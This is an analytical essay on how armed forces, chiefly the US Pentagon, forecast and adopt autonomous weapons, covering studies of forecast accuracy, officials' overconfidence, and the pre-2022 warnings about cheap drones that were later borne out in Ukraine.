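# How armed forces forecast and adopt autonomous weapons, and what their record with drones predicts for AI agents

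## From forecast to fielded force: the steps and the terms

Autonomous weapons do some of their work, such as navigating or choosing a target, without a person directing every step. Armed forces have studied them for decades and keep advisory boards, laboratories and intelligence staffs whose job includes spotting such technology early. Even so, most forces were unprepared for the cheap drones that came to dominate the fighting in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

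Since 2016 the Pentagon has bought plenty of drones but struggled to adopt affordable ones in large numbers, and ignorance alone does not explain this. In June of that year the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, published a study of autonomy with a photograph of a small quadcopter on sale for $400 on the Chinese trading site Alibaba. The quadcopter navigated by satellite, sent back live video and, according to the advertisement, could carry one kilogram for 18 minutes. The board did not call it an attack drone, but printed the picture in a section on what adversaries might do to American forces, a page after warning that swarms of low-cost vehicles could exhaust a defender's weapons. Ten years later the Pentagon was still setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Its organisers aim to have it working in a first form by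 1 October 2027, and a full combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Eight steps

Armed forces go through roughly eight steps between first forecasting a weapon and having a unit that fights well with it: forecast, requirement, budget, development and testing, purchase, training and doctrine, use, and feedback. Most armed forces have some version of each step, and the American version is unusually well documented.

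Forecasters use research results, commercial products and intelligence about other states to predict what kind of machine will exist, by when, and how it will matter. Nobody has to act on a forecast until there is a requirement, the official statement of what a new piece of equipment must do. Usually nobody may spend money without one. The officers who write it start from a forecast or from a gap that commanders have reported, and list demands such as range, payload and resistance to jamming. In November 2025 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the Pentagon to abolish its long-standing system for writing requirements, but somebody still has to turn a need into a specification.

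Budget officials consider the requirement alongside all the others and fund some of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) divides the American process into four phases. Planners turn national strategy into guidance on priorities. Each military department or agency uses that guidance to write a five-year spending plan. Comptrollers turn the first year of the plan into a budget request to Congress. Finally, once spending starts, officials review what it achieved. The cycle typically begins more than two years before the year of spending.

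Engineers and testers then receive the requirement and the money, and pass on a design with evidence that it works. According to *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, major programmes now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, while commercial technology cycles last months. That figure covers the most expensive programmes, including warships, fighter aircraft and nuclear missiles, so it should not be read as the time a quadcopter needs, but it gives an idea of the pace people in the system are used to.

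Purchasing officials turn the finished design into equipment in quantity. Instructors and commanders then prepare units to fight with it by running courses and writing doctrine (a force's official teaching on how to fight). In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board told the services that to adopt autonomous systems quickly, they should cover seven things: doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership and education, personnel, and facilities.

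Units try all this in exercises or in war and learn what broke, what helped and how the enemy responded. Feedback means getting that knowledge to the people who write requirements, design equipment and train soldiers. It matters most in wartime, because the enemy finds ways to counter each new weapon, which then has to be changed. The formal American feedback step is the budget review, in which officials compare a programme's results with its objectives. This review can show that a programme is late or has missed its targets, but it is a poor way to learn about recent changes in enemy tactics, such as a switch to new jamming frequencies. The successful companies that GAO studied put prototypes in front of users throughout development and reconsider the case for each product at least every six months.

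Real programmes are messier than this. An older overview, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, reduces the official process to three steps (identify a need, set a budget, acquire the weapon) and counts design, testing, deployment, upkeep and disposal as parts of acquisition. Soldiers who need a quadcopter quickly can buy one in a shop and work out the doctrine afterwards. But somebody has to do each kind of work eventually, and a delay at one step holds up whatever depends on it.

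Absorption means making a new technology a working part of a force, through purchase, training, careers, doctrine and supply. A force can buy a technology without absorbing it. The US Army's contractors produced nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets for close combat, and most will now go into storage because they do not meet soldiers' needs, GAO found. Training would not have made the headsets usable. Careers are the least visible part of absorption. A sergeant who is good with drones needs a post to fill and some prospect of promotion, or he will move to other work. One of the first tasks for the organisers of the new American command was to direct the services on career fields for robotics, with a deadline of 4 December 2026.

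Military innovation is a large change in how a force fights, in its organisation and methods as well as its equipment. A force can absorb a technology without innovating. For example, an army has absorbed the quadcopter once it gives every infantry company one for scouting, trains the operators and supplies spare parts, even if it otherwise fights as it did before. To innovate, it would have to reorganise its companies around drones and change how they attack and defend.

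### Drones, autonomy and AI agents

A drone is an uncrewed air, land or sea vehicle that a person may steer remotely or that may steer itself part of the time. The most expensive drones cost many thousands of times as much as the cheapest. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small one that its pilot flies using the view from its onboard camera, and it usually carries explosives into the target. Racing hobbyists flew FPV drones before soldiers did, and the web address of the Alibaba advertisement that the board cited in 2016 already included the letters FPV.

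No one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the disagreement has become more awkward as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons. In 2016, the Defense Science Board based its account of autonomy on delegation, in which a person hands a decision to some entity that may then act within set limits. It called a system "autonomous" only if it can put together and choose among different courses of action, and "automated" if it only follows fixed rules. The board conceded that no machine or person is fully autonomous in the strict sense, and said that it would sometimes refer to autonomous capabilities instead of autonomous systems.

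Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out part of a task without a person directing each step, and it comes in degrees. It is more informative to ask which parts of the task the machine does, and what a person can still stop, than to classify a weapon as autonomous or not. Such classification mostly produces arguments about borderline cases.

The pilot of a remotely flown drone watches the video, picks the route, finds the target and decides when to strike. The drone keeps itself level and may hold its position when the pilot lets go of the controls, so it has a little autonomy, but none that affects whom it hits. In 2016, the vast majority of the US military's robotic and uncrewed systems were remotely operated.

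Now suppose the drone can steer itself for the last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software follows that patch of the image and flies the drone into the vehicle. A person still chooses the target, and the software steers for only a few seconds, but the practical difference is large because the drone can finish its attack after the enemy has jammed the radio link. Jamming, deceiving or intercepting an enemy's radio and navigation signals is called electronic warfare, and it is a common way to stop a drone that depends on its pilot. By the board's stricter test, one could call this software merely automated, since it does not choose among courses of action, but the label matters little here.

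An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic gives a military example in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026). A commander tells the agent in ordinary language that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent works out what information would help and searches the sensor data. It might find a trace of blue on three cameras that matches the hostage's clothing. It then gives an answer with a probability and its reasons. If the evidence is too thin, it can point another sensor at the trucks and try again, repeating the loop of planning, acting and checking until it reaches the goal or stops. Older command systems could not do this, because programmers had to anticipate every goal before deployment. Such a system could raise an alarm when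 something crossed a perimeter, but a commander could not tell it halfway through an operation to start looking for a hostage.

The agent in this example operates only on a computer. In 2016 the Defense Science Board called software that plans or advises "autonomy at rest", and robots and vehicles "autonomy in motion". The examples also show why autonomy can't be ranked on a single scale. The self-steering drone has almost no discretion, but its action ends in an explosion. The agent has wide discretion over how to search and how to interpret conflicting evidence, but it may have no authority to fire a weapon. If a commander strikes a truck on its advice, though, the agent has helped choose the target. Davidovic thinks this leaves human judgement at that stage largely ineffective. Even if that goes too far, a rule about who fires the weapon would not cover the agent's part in choosing the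 target.

### Three ways to go wrong

A new weapon can catch an armed force unprepared in three ways. The force may not foresee the technology (a failure of foresight), may foresee it but misjudge how much it will matter (a failure of judgement), or may judge its importance correctly but still not adopt it (a failure of absorption).

*Capability Surprise*, an earlier study (Defense Science Board, 2009), made a similar division. It reviewed events that had surprised the United States, from Pearl Harbor to the roadside bombs of Iraq, and concluded that in nearly every case someone had foreseen the event. The failure lay in deciding which warnings to act on, and how far. The study separated "surprising" surprises, where the warning was hard to pick out among hundreds of others, from "known" surprises, where the evidence was clear and the country still did not prepare. Most of the reasons for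 surprise on its list fit one of the three failures. Officials who imagined a weapon but thought it years away had failed at foresight, at least about timing. Those who did not anticipate its strategic impact had failed at judgement. Others knew that something was likely and understood what it would mean, but "didn't pursue it appropriately", which is close to a failure of absorption.

I would be wary of leaning too hard on the finding that someone always knew.

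People who conduct post-mortems look for a warning of what happened, and if there were enough warnings, one will nearly always fit. An institution should therefore be credited with foresight only if its planners knew of the forecast and thought it likely, not just because its library held one correct document.

The types of failure also overlap, as the board's own example of the atomic bomb shows. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the danger of a German bomb. By the board's account, Roosevelt put $6,000 a year into studying the problem and moved decisively only two years later. The board treats this as a failure to act on clear evidence, but it could as easily be a failure of judgement, since in 1939 nobody had shown that a bomb was practical.

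The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A force that fails at foresight needs to look more widely. It can send its scientists to work in outside laboratories and collect more technical intelligence, both of which the board recommended in 2016. These measures are fairly cheap, but they don't help a force that already has the right forecast.

Armed forces need tests to guard against misjudgement. Commanders can learn what a cheap weapon would do to them by building a few and trying them out, or by using a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to beat its own side. The Defense Science Board wanted officials to narrow the many possibilities to a worrying few, study those in depth and then assess them against American capabilities, because no country can afford to prepare for everything. A force can also misjudge in the other direction, by spending heavily on a technology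 that turns out not to matter.

When the problem is absorption, another study is almost useless. The force needs money it can move quickly, people with authority to spend it, and then instructors, posts and spare parts. In 2009 the board proposed a permanent office for rapid fielding, with flexible funds and small project teams. The teams would plan from the start for one of the services to take over each project. In 2016 the board wrote that special organisations of this type had sped up the fielding of cruise missiles and remotely piloted vehicles, but that moving their projects into the regular services had "proven difficult".

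The Pentagon sees its current problem as one of absorption. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), the new command is meant to deal with an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology. If that is the problem, a headquarters with its own buying powers is worth trying, but faster buying will help less than its sponsors hope if senior officers also doubt that cheap drones would matter in the wars they expect to fight.

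Outsiders often struggle to tell which of these failures is happening. A failure of foresight leaves no documents about the technology, or only obscure ones. The other two can look alike. In both, leaders may spend years calling a technology vital in speeches and strategies while budgeting little for it, either because they don't believe what they signed or because they believe it but can't move the money.

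## How accurately defence establishments forecast technology

Foresight is easier to check than judgement or absorption because many forecasters publish dated predictions. Several researchers have graded old predictions about technology. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, the share they graded as right ranged from 14% to 89%, and much of that range comes from differences in what each researcher counted as right.

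### How forecasters work

Armed forces often begin a forecast by asking a panel of experts. In the late 1980s the US Army asked the National Academy of Sciences which technologies would matter most to ground warfare in the next century. The committees for the resulting study, STAR21, worked for about four years. They predicted progress in eight fields, from electronics to atmospheric science, roughly 15 years ahead, and research trends about 30 years ahead. Panels can draw on knowledge that nobody has written down, but their predictions depend heavily on who the members are. Lyons, Chait and Willcox reviewed STAR21 at the request of the Army's chief scientist in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), and thought the predictions reflected some members' biases.

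Other analysts plot a measure of performance over time and extend the line. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) does this for seven centuries of direct-fire weapons, from archers to tanks. Its measure is roughly the energy a weapon can direct at its target per second, divided by the weight of the whole system. That figure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since. Extending the line gives a rough figure for the weapons of 2045 but does not show what they will look like. Because the measure is based on energy, it would also barely reflect the advantage of a weapon whose strength was its low price.

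Scenario writers describe several possible futures and ask what a force would need in each. In a wargame, officers play both sides of an imagined conflict, perhaps with weapons that do not exist yet, while umpires decide what happens. Either method can help planners judge how much a weapon would matter, which a list of technologies cannot do. Both are hard to score for accuracy because neither claims to predict what will happen.

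### The 1990s forecasts for 2020

The most encouraging evidence comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, whose chief scientist and director graded forecasts from the decade after the Cold War. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) found five sources that had described the military technology of about 2020: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a Brookings Institution book, the papers of an Army project called Army After Next, and a novel by a serving Army intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, anything strictly naval or airborne, and anything too vague to judge, then reduced the rest to 81 short statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided".

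Ten senior civilian US Army scientists then judged the statements independently. Each could skip statements outside their field, so every statement had between four and ten judges, for 637 assessments in all. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its tests, somebody was selling one, or some force was using one, even as an experiment. Judges could also give partial credit. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view instead of the average, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

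The average mark was 0.76, or 76%. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) earned at least half marks. Kott and Perconti also assessed for themselves whether each statement had pointed to a field that had since made significant advances and still attracted research money. At least 72 had, which is the source of the 89%. This is a more lenient test. Electromagnetic guns would presumably have passed it in 2018, yet the US Navy cancelled its own in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), a survey of inflated hopes for American weapons.

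Kott and Perconti (2025) restated the result for the NATO Defense College in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, putting accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition. If half marks count as failures, 59 statements pass and accuracy falls to 73%.

Forecasters did much better on information than on hardware. The 38 statements about sensing, cyber and electronic warfare, and command and control averaged 87%. The 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 65%, and the worst category, weapons fired at targets in direct view, averaged 50%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Contradictions in the list account for a little of it. One forecaster predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft, while another predicted no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, and two statements about electromagnetic guns also contradict each other.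 At least one statement in each pair had to fail, but dropping those two failures would raise the hardware average only to about 68%.

Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had already found the same pattern in 100 civilian and military forecasts from 1967. His panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. He suggested that by 1967 computing had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for long enough that forecasters could follow the trend.

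Some of the predictions behind the 76% score were safe. Around 2000, it was easy to predict that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield, or that satellites and JSTARS radar aircraft would track enemy forces, since JSTARS had already done so in the Gulf War of 1991. Kott and Perconti offer no baseline, such as the score of somebody who assumed that every promising prototype of 1995 would work by 2020, so it is hard to judge how impressive 76% is. But they were also hard on the forecasters. Where a forecaster had written that a technology might arrive if research went well, they changed this to a flat prediction that it would. One of the five forecasters had discussed his uncertainties at length, and the scoring left all of them out.

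They also did not count technologies that no one on their list had predicted, and they call this perhaps the most profound limitation of the work. Lyons and colleagues did count such misses when they asked senior Army scientists to grade STAR21. The overall grade was about a C. Roughly a quarter of the topics were about right, a quarter had progressed more slowly than forecast, and most of the rest were wrong or missing. Among much else, the committees had failed to anticipate the World Wide Web, the spread of personal computers, the wireless revolution, handheld satellite navigation and very small drones.

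Most of those are information technologies, the field in which Kott and Perconti found forecasters most accurate. The two results are compatible because experts are usually right when they predict that a particular information technology will work, but they fail to name some that will matter and are poor at guessing how millions of people will use them. The exact share of misses matters less than the examples, because a reviewer with hindsight can always think of one more thing a committee should have mentioned.

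### Whether and when

The Army laboratory's rules count a forecast for 2020 as correct if the technology existed by then, even if it appeared in 2003. Other researchers have scored forecasts on when the technology arrived as well as whether it did. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), which grew out of work for the Pentagon's research office, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. A prediction made in 1996 for 2020 would succeed only if the event happened between about 2013 and 2027. By that standard, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones.

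The difference in scoring rules probably explains much of the gap between 14% and 76%, although the two teams also scored different forecasts. The stricter rule has some merit for armed forces, because planners who expect a weapon in 2020 and encounter it in 2003 have been surprised, even if their forecast passes the laboratory's test.

Forecasters who used quantitative methods, such as trend lines, were more accurate than those who relied on opinion. But Fye and colleagues also found that events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen at some point. They concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late, so planners cannot correct them by adding a few years.

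A later study by the same consultancy supports part of this. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, analysed 423 predictions made at least ten years ahead, on subjects including technology, population and the economy. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion. But this time forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than ten-year forecasts, perhaps partly because longer forecasts were given a wider window in which to count as correct. Her team could verify only 57% of the usable predictions it had collected, and the rest may have been vaguer or less accurate.

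Specialists may improve forecasts less than armed forces assume. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what followed and found that expertise in the particular field made no difference to accuracy, and that general technical expertise made little.

This suggests using a broad panel to list the technologies and trend data to estimate when they will arrive, although a new kind of weapon often has no trend to measure.

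### True forecasts that planners cannot use

Suppose an Army planner had known in 1997 that somebody would have a precision-guided mortar round by 2020. The planner still would not have known how to prepare for it. If each round cost as much as a car, crews would save it for special targets. If it cost little more than an ordinary round, every mortar team would fire it routinely, and armies would have to rethink how they shelter and move. The planner would also need to know whether factories could make a hundred a month or a hundred thousand, and whether the first buyer would be the planner's own army, a rival or a militia. And if the round steered by satellite signals, an enemy with a good jammer might make it less effective within weeks.

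The forecast is equally true in all these cases, but the sensible purchases are completely different in each. Much of the 1990s list has the same problem, including a prediction, made in three of the five sources, that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets. Kott acknowledged in 2019 that the study had scored features rather than numbers.

He and Perconti left out adoption because they wanted to measure forecasts of technology alone, and how widely a force fields a weapon depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. That is the right choice for a laboratory director deciding what research to fund. But they also assume that once conflict comes, a tested technology "will be available to be pressed into production and operation", which ignores the problem of how armed forces absorb new technology.

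Defence establishments are particularly weak at forecasting countermeasures. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses the term "fallacy of the last move" for the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage, as if the enemy would not respond. In the early 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on a single missile. The technology worked as American policymakers expected, but they were wrong to expect that their lead in it would last a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own version and put it on larger missiles that could carry more warheads, which left both sides' land-based missiles more exposed to a first strike. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, have so far followed a milder version of this pattern. They arrived as forecast and Russia has fired them at Ukraine, but Ukrainian defenders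 have intercepted many, and the rest have done little more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

Wise's comparison suggests that this problem is old. Americans who predicted the effects of new technology between 1890 and 1940 were significantly less accurate than those who predicted the technology itself. Military planners mostly need to predict the effects, and they may also lack the evidence to do so. Connable (2026) argues in *Betting on blue* that NATO bases its forecasts of land warfare on inadequate data about actual ground combat.

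A forecast can also be useful even if it turns out to be false. In *Better Forecasts*, the consultant John Vanston judges forecasts by whether they lead to better decisions. He points out that the best ones often never come true because somebody acted to prevent what they described. Simply counting how many forecasts came true would treat these as errors.

### How sure officials are

The scoring so far does not account for how confident forecasters were. A planner who is 95% sure of a forecast will spend differently from one who is 60% sure, so it matters whether that confidence is justified. Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives each of many statements a 70% chance, about 70% of them turn out to be true.

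Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested the calibration of 1,894 national security officials at four military colleges and schools in Canada, Norway, the United States and the NATO system. About three-quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians, and they came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials made 63,130 judgements between 2015 and 2023.

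The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Civilians and officers, men and women, and all nineteen groups of students were overconfident.

Friedman graded them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Take 100 statements of which 57 are true. An official who says 90% to every one of them has an average score of

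0.57 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.90)² ≈ 0.354

An official with the same knowledge who says 57% each time scores

0.57 × (1 − 0.57)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.57)² ≈ 0.245

The difference, 0.109, is the square of the gap between 90% and 57%, and is due entirely to overconfidence. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250, so the modest official does only slightly better. To do much better, people also have to tell true statements from false ones. An official whose 90% judgements came true 90% of the time would score 0.09.

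The average official in the study scored 0.280, and 68% scored worse than 0.250. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

They also leaned towards false positives, too readily believing whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that, for example, ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An official who reads a briefing on whether a new weapon will transform warfare may therefore lean towards yes partly because of how the question was worded. This bias helps explain enthusiasm for railguns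 more than neglect of cheap drones, because it inflates belief in ideas that somebody has already proposed.

A short warning improved officials' estimates. Friedman had a random group of officials read about the overconfidence of earlier students, which took them two minutes on average. They scored 0.274, against 0.291 for those who did not read it (lower is better), almost entirely because they became more cautious. That is a good result for two minutes of reading, though they would still have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

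Friedman treats the survey answers as evidence of officials' intuition, because people put less effort into a questionnaire than into a real decision. Only 2,546 of the judgements were forecasts, and the rest concerned facts that the officials could in principle have known. The officials were even more overconfident on the forecasts, but those questions may have been harder. Friedman's examples also come from war, politics and economics, not from new technology. The results are therefore better evidence about the people who receive technology forecasts than about the people who write them.

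The results differ for professional analysts. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them underconfident. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than they had predicted. Nicholas Miller found that American intelligence estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons began overconfident and improved over time. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

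The most likely explanation is that analysts work slowly, on subjects they know, under editors who dislike bold claims, whereas Friedman's officials answered quickly on a wide range of topics. If so, his advice should be applied with care. He suggests treating a likely outcome as closer to 60% than 90%, and applying the same discount to other people's advice. An official who did that to the Canadian unit's forecasts would make them worse. A force can only know which correction to apply if it tracks the accuracy of its own forecasters, and most do not. Lack of time is a weak excuse, since running the survey, processing the answers and giving feedback took about twenty minutes per group.

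### AI forecasters

On short-range questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots in its tournaments. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26, a difference well within chance. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place in late August in the separate Metaculus Cup, which people and bots enter together.

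Answering the questions in these contests is very different from forecasting the weapons of 2045. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 as a typical question, and all the questions in that tournament had answers within five months. Nobody can yet score an AI system's 20-year forecasts. An armed force could already use one as a cheap second opinion on near-term questions, such as whether a supplier will deliver on time.

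Planners would gain more from conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular step. For example, a general deciding whether to buy 100,000 cheap weapons needs an estimate of how soon the enemy would learn to counter them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do.

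## What was foreseen about cheap drones before 2022

Between 2012 and 2016 a handful of Americans, some of them senior officials, warned that enemies would attack US forces with large numbers of cheap drones. They foresaw the danger but mostly misjudged the kind of drone. They expected swarms of robots that would coordinate among themselves, whereas most drones in Ukraine have had their own pilot.

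### The Defense Science Board's two warnings

The Defense Science Board warned about enemy drones four years before it printed the photograph of the $400 quadcopter. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), its task force wrote that uncrewed vehicles in enemy hands might be the next "knowable" surprise. The task force had looked for American plans or wargames on how to counter such vehicles and found little of either.

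Much of that chapter concerns China and large aircraft, but it also has a short, prescient passage on weaker enemies. The task force wrote that such enemies could build inexpensive drones as fast as American forces destroyed them, while spending far less than the defender. The United States had few dedicated defences except fighters and surface-to-air missiles. If enemy drones could watch the battlefield in real time, they would expose American units to ambush. If they could also strike, those units might have to disperse, which would make it harder to move or to concentrate for an attack. This fairly describes the front in Ukraine some ten years later. The task force also noted that remotely operated drones depend on vulnerable radio links, and that American crews had only flown theirs where nobody contested the air.

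The Defense Science Board returned to the subject in 2016, in three pages of a study about a hundred pages long. It argued that the technology was on sale all over the world, so enemies would use it, and the Pentagon should prepare at once. The board compared the situation with cyber warfare, where the Pentagon had concentrated on attacking others, neglected its own defences and was now spending large sums to patch them.

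The board's examples ranged from cheap to expensive. The $400 quadcopter also had a thermal sensor and sonar. A larger six-rotor drone from a Massachusetts firm could carry 9 kg and fly for about two hours. A Chinese underwater drone could travel 1,000 kilometres and stay at sea for 30 days. The board suggested countering the low-cost swarms it warned about by deceiving their software, overloading their processors or disrupting the enemy's supply chain. The first two methods work only against drones with some autonomy.

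Recommendation 11 followed from this. The board asked the Deputy Secretary of Defense to take "immediate action" by giving three sets of orders:

- The acquisition chief should bring together specialists to develop and test ways of defeating autonomous systems, build imitations of enemy systems as test targets, and set up a permanent red team.
- The intelligence chief should give foreign autonomous systems a higher priority in collection and analysis.
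- The heads of the services should equip the units that play the enemy in exercises with autonomous systems and with counters to them, and use the lessons in doctrine and training.

The Deputy Secretary, Bob Work, hardly needed persuading. In January 2014, a few months before he took office, he had written that miniature robots would allow a force to deploy "massive numbers of platforms" and saturate an enemy's defences. That November Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, asked the board to compare large numbers of simple, disposable objects with small numbers of complex ones. *Unleash the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes both episodes. The Pentagon's civilian leaders therefore deserve credit for foresight, since they knew of the general idea and at least one of them believed it.

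### What became of Recommendation 11

The Pentagon twice ordered another study. In May 2017 the acting acquisition chief, James MacStravic, directed the Defense Science Board to form a task force on "counter-autonomy", Inside Defense reported. Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave much the same order in June 2018. He expected the work to take nine to 12 months, with a report no more than three months later, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD Instructs Defense Science Board to Convene Task Force on Autonomous Threats*. The board's report, *Counter Autonomy*, is dated September 2020, a year after Griffin's deadline and more than four years after the original recommendation.

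The task force "struggled to find programs" anywhere in government focused on countering enemy autonomy. Officials were concentrating on fielding American systems. The task force recommended red teams, a unit that would imitate enemy autonomy in exercises, and a community of specialists modelled on the one for stealth aircraft. The board had asked for nearly all of this in 2016 and had made the same comparison with stealth. Both chairs of the 2016 study also sat on the new task force.

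The one large exception was countering drones in the air, for which the task force found many programmes. This is the part of Recommendation 11 that bears most directly on cheap quadcopters. Recommendation 11 is therefore better evidence that Pentagon officials treated small drones as a separate nuisance, to be handled with jammers and guns, and did not ask what a whole army of them could do. It is weak evidence that the Pentagon ignored them. Despite these programmes, an October 2022 article from NDU Press (2022), the publisher of the National Defense University, judged that no approach had adequately addressed the strategic risk of drone swarms.

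Outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence agencies did their share, because the public summary withholds the 2020 recommendation on intelligence.

### Scharre and Hammes

The best-known forecast came from Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He made it in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II: The Coming Swarm* (2014) and developed it the next year in articles and Senate testimony.

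Between 2001 and 2008 the US Navy's base budget grew by 22% after inflation and the Air Force's by 27%, yet the number of ships fell by 10% and the number of aircraft by 20%. Enemies were meanwhile acquiring precise missiles and had fewer targets to aim them at. In *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015), Scharre argued that cheap uncrewed vehicles could reverse the decline in numbers. A commander can accept losing a vehicle with nobody on board, the enemy has to use ammunition on each one, and most defences can deal with only so many at once. Scharre recommended a mix rather than replacing everything with cheap machines.

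Scharre's next inference failed. *Unleash the Swarm* argued that controlling each of a force's thousands of drones remotely would be "cost-prohibitive" because of the people required, so the drones would have to cooperate by themselves, with one person commanding many. But Russia and Ukraine found the people, and CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) reports that most drones in the war still had human pilots and did not belong to broad networks. In autumn 2025, *Achtung—Swarm!* (Bolen 2025) still compared combat drones to the tanks and aircraft of the First World War, which armies used singly or in small groups. Scharre was probably thinking of a small professional force in which every operator is expensive. An army that has mobilised hundreds of thousands of people, and is losing many of them at the front, can easily decide that a pilot for each drone is worth having.

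T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the National Defense University, was more specific, and so easier to catch out. Hammes (2016), in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, predicted that a small factory with 100 3D printers could make 10,000 drones a day. He seems to have got there as follows. Researchers at the University of Virginia could print a drone in a day, and manufacturers expected printers to become up to 100 times faster, so 100 printers would make

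100 × 100 × 1 = 10,000 drones a day

or about 3.65 million a year. The hundredfold improvement was a hope, and Hammes conceded that assembly and shipping would then become the bottleneck. Ukraine did go on to make drones by the million, but its workshops mostly put them together from mass-produced motors, cameras and circuit boards, many of them Chinese, and used printers for fittings. Hammes came close on the quantity and was wrong about the method.

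He also thought cheap drones were so dangerous because of artificial intelligence. He expected drones that found their own targets to be immune to jamming, and believed that small commercial drones already carried much of the necessary software. But he added that remotely controlled drones would probably appear first, and that hobbyists were already flying fast drones using goggles. That passing remark comes closer to describing the FPV drone than anything in the board's studies.

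| Forecast | Source | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of cheap drones strain or exhaust defences | Defense Science Board, Scharre, Hammes | Right |
| Commercial technology gives weaker forces precise weapons | Defense Science Board, Hammes | Right |
| Small drones destroy parked aircraft and supply vehicles | Hammes | Right; Ukraine hit Russian bombers on their airfields in June 2025 |
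| Remote control comes before full autonomy | Hammes | Right |
| Cheap drones favour the defender on land | Hammes | Mostly right in Ukraine |
| One person commands a large cooperating swarm | Scharre | Early |
| Drones choose their own targets, so jamming fails | Hammes | Early |
| 3D printers turn out drones in bulk | Hammes | Wrong about the method |
| Old armoured vehicles, converted into robots, lead attacks | Scharre | Early at best |
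| New explosives double the power of small drones | Hammes | Wrong; ordinary warheads were enough |

Earlier studies of forecasting found that people predict a technology better than its effects. Scharre and Hammes instead got most of the effects right, but were wrong about much of the engineering or expected it too soon. Their record is weak evidence, since people remember them largely because events bore them out.

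### Warnings from the battlefield

Forecasters could also learn from the war in eastern Ukraine, where Russian forces used drones from 2014 to find targets for their artillery. In July of that year, rockets wrecked a Ukrainian column at Zelenopillya in a few minutes, and survivors recalled drones overhead beforehand. In a December 2016 handbook, the US Army's Asymmetric Warfare Group, which studied new enemy methods, described the combination of drones, massed artillery and heavy jamming. American readers could conclude that drones mattered because they found targets for artillery, and that a capable enemy would jam them. Meanwhile, Ukrainian volunteers were buying commercial drones and adapting them for the front.

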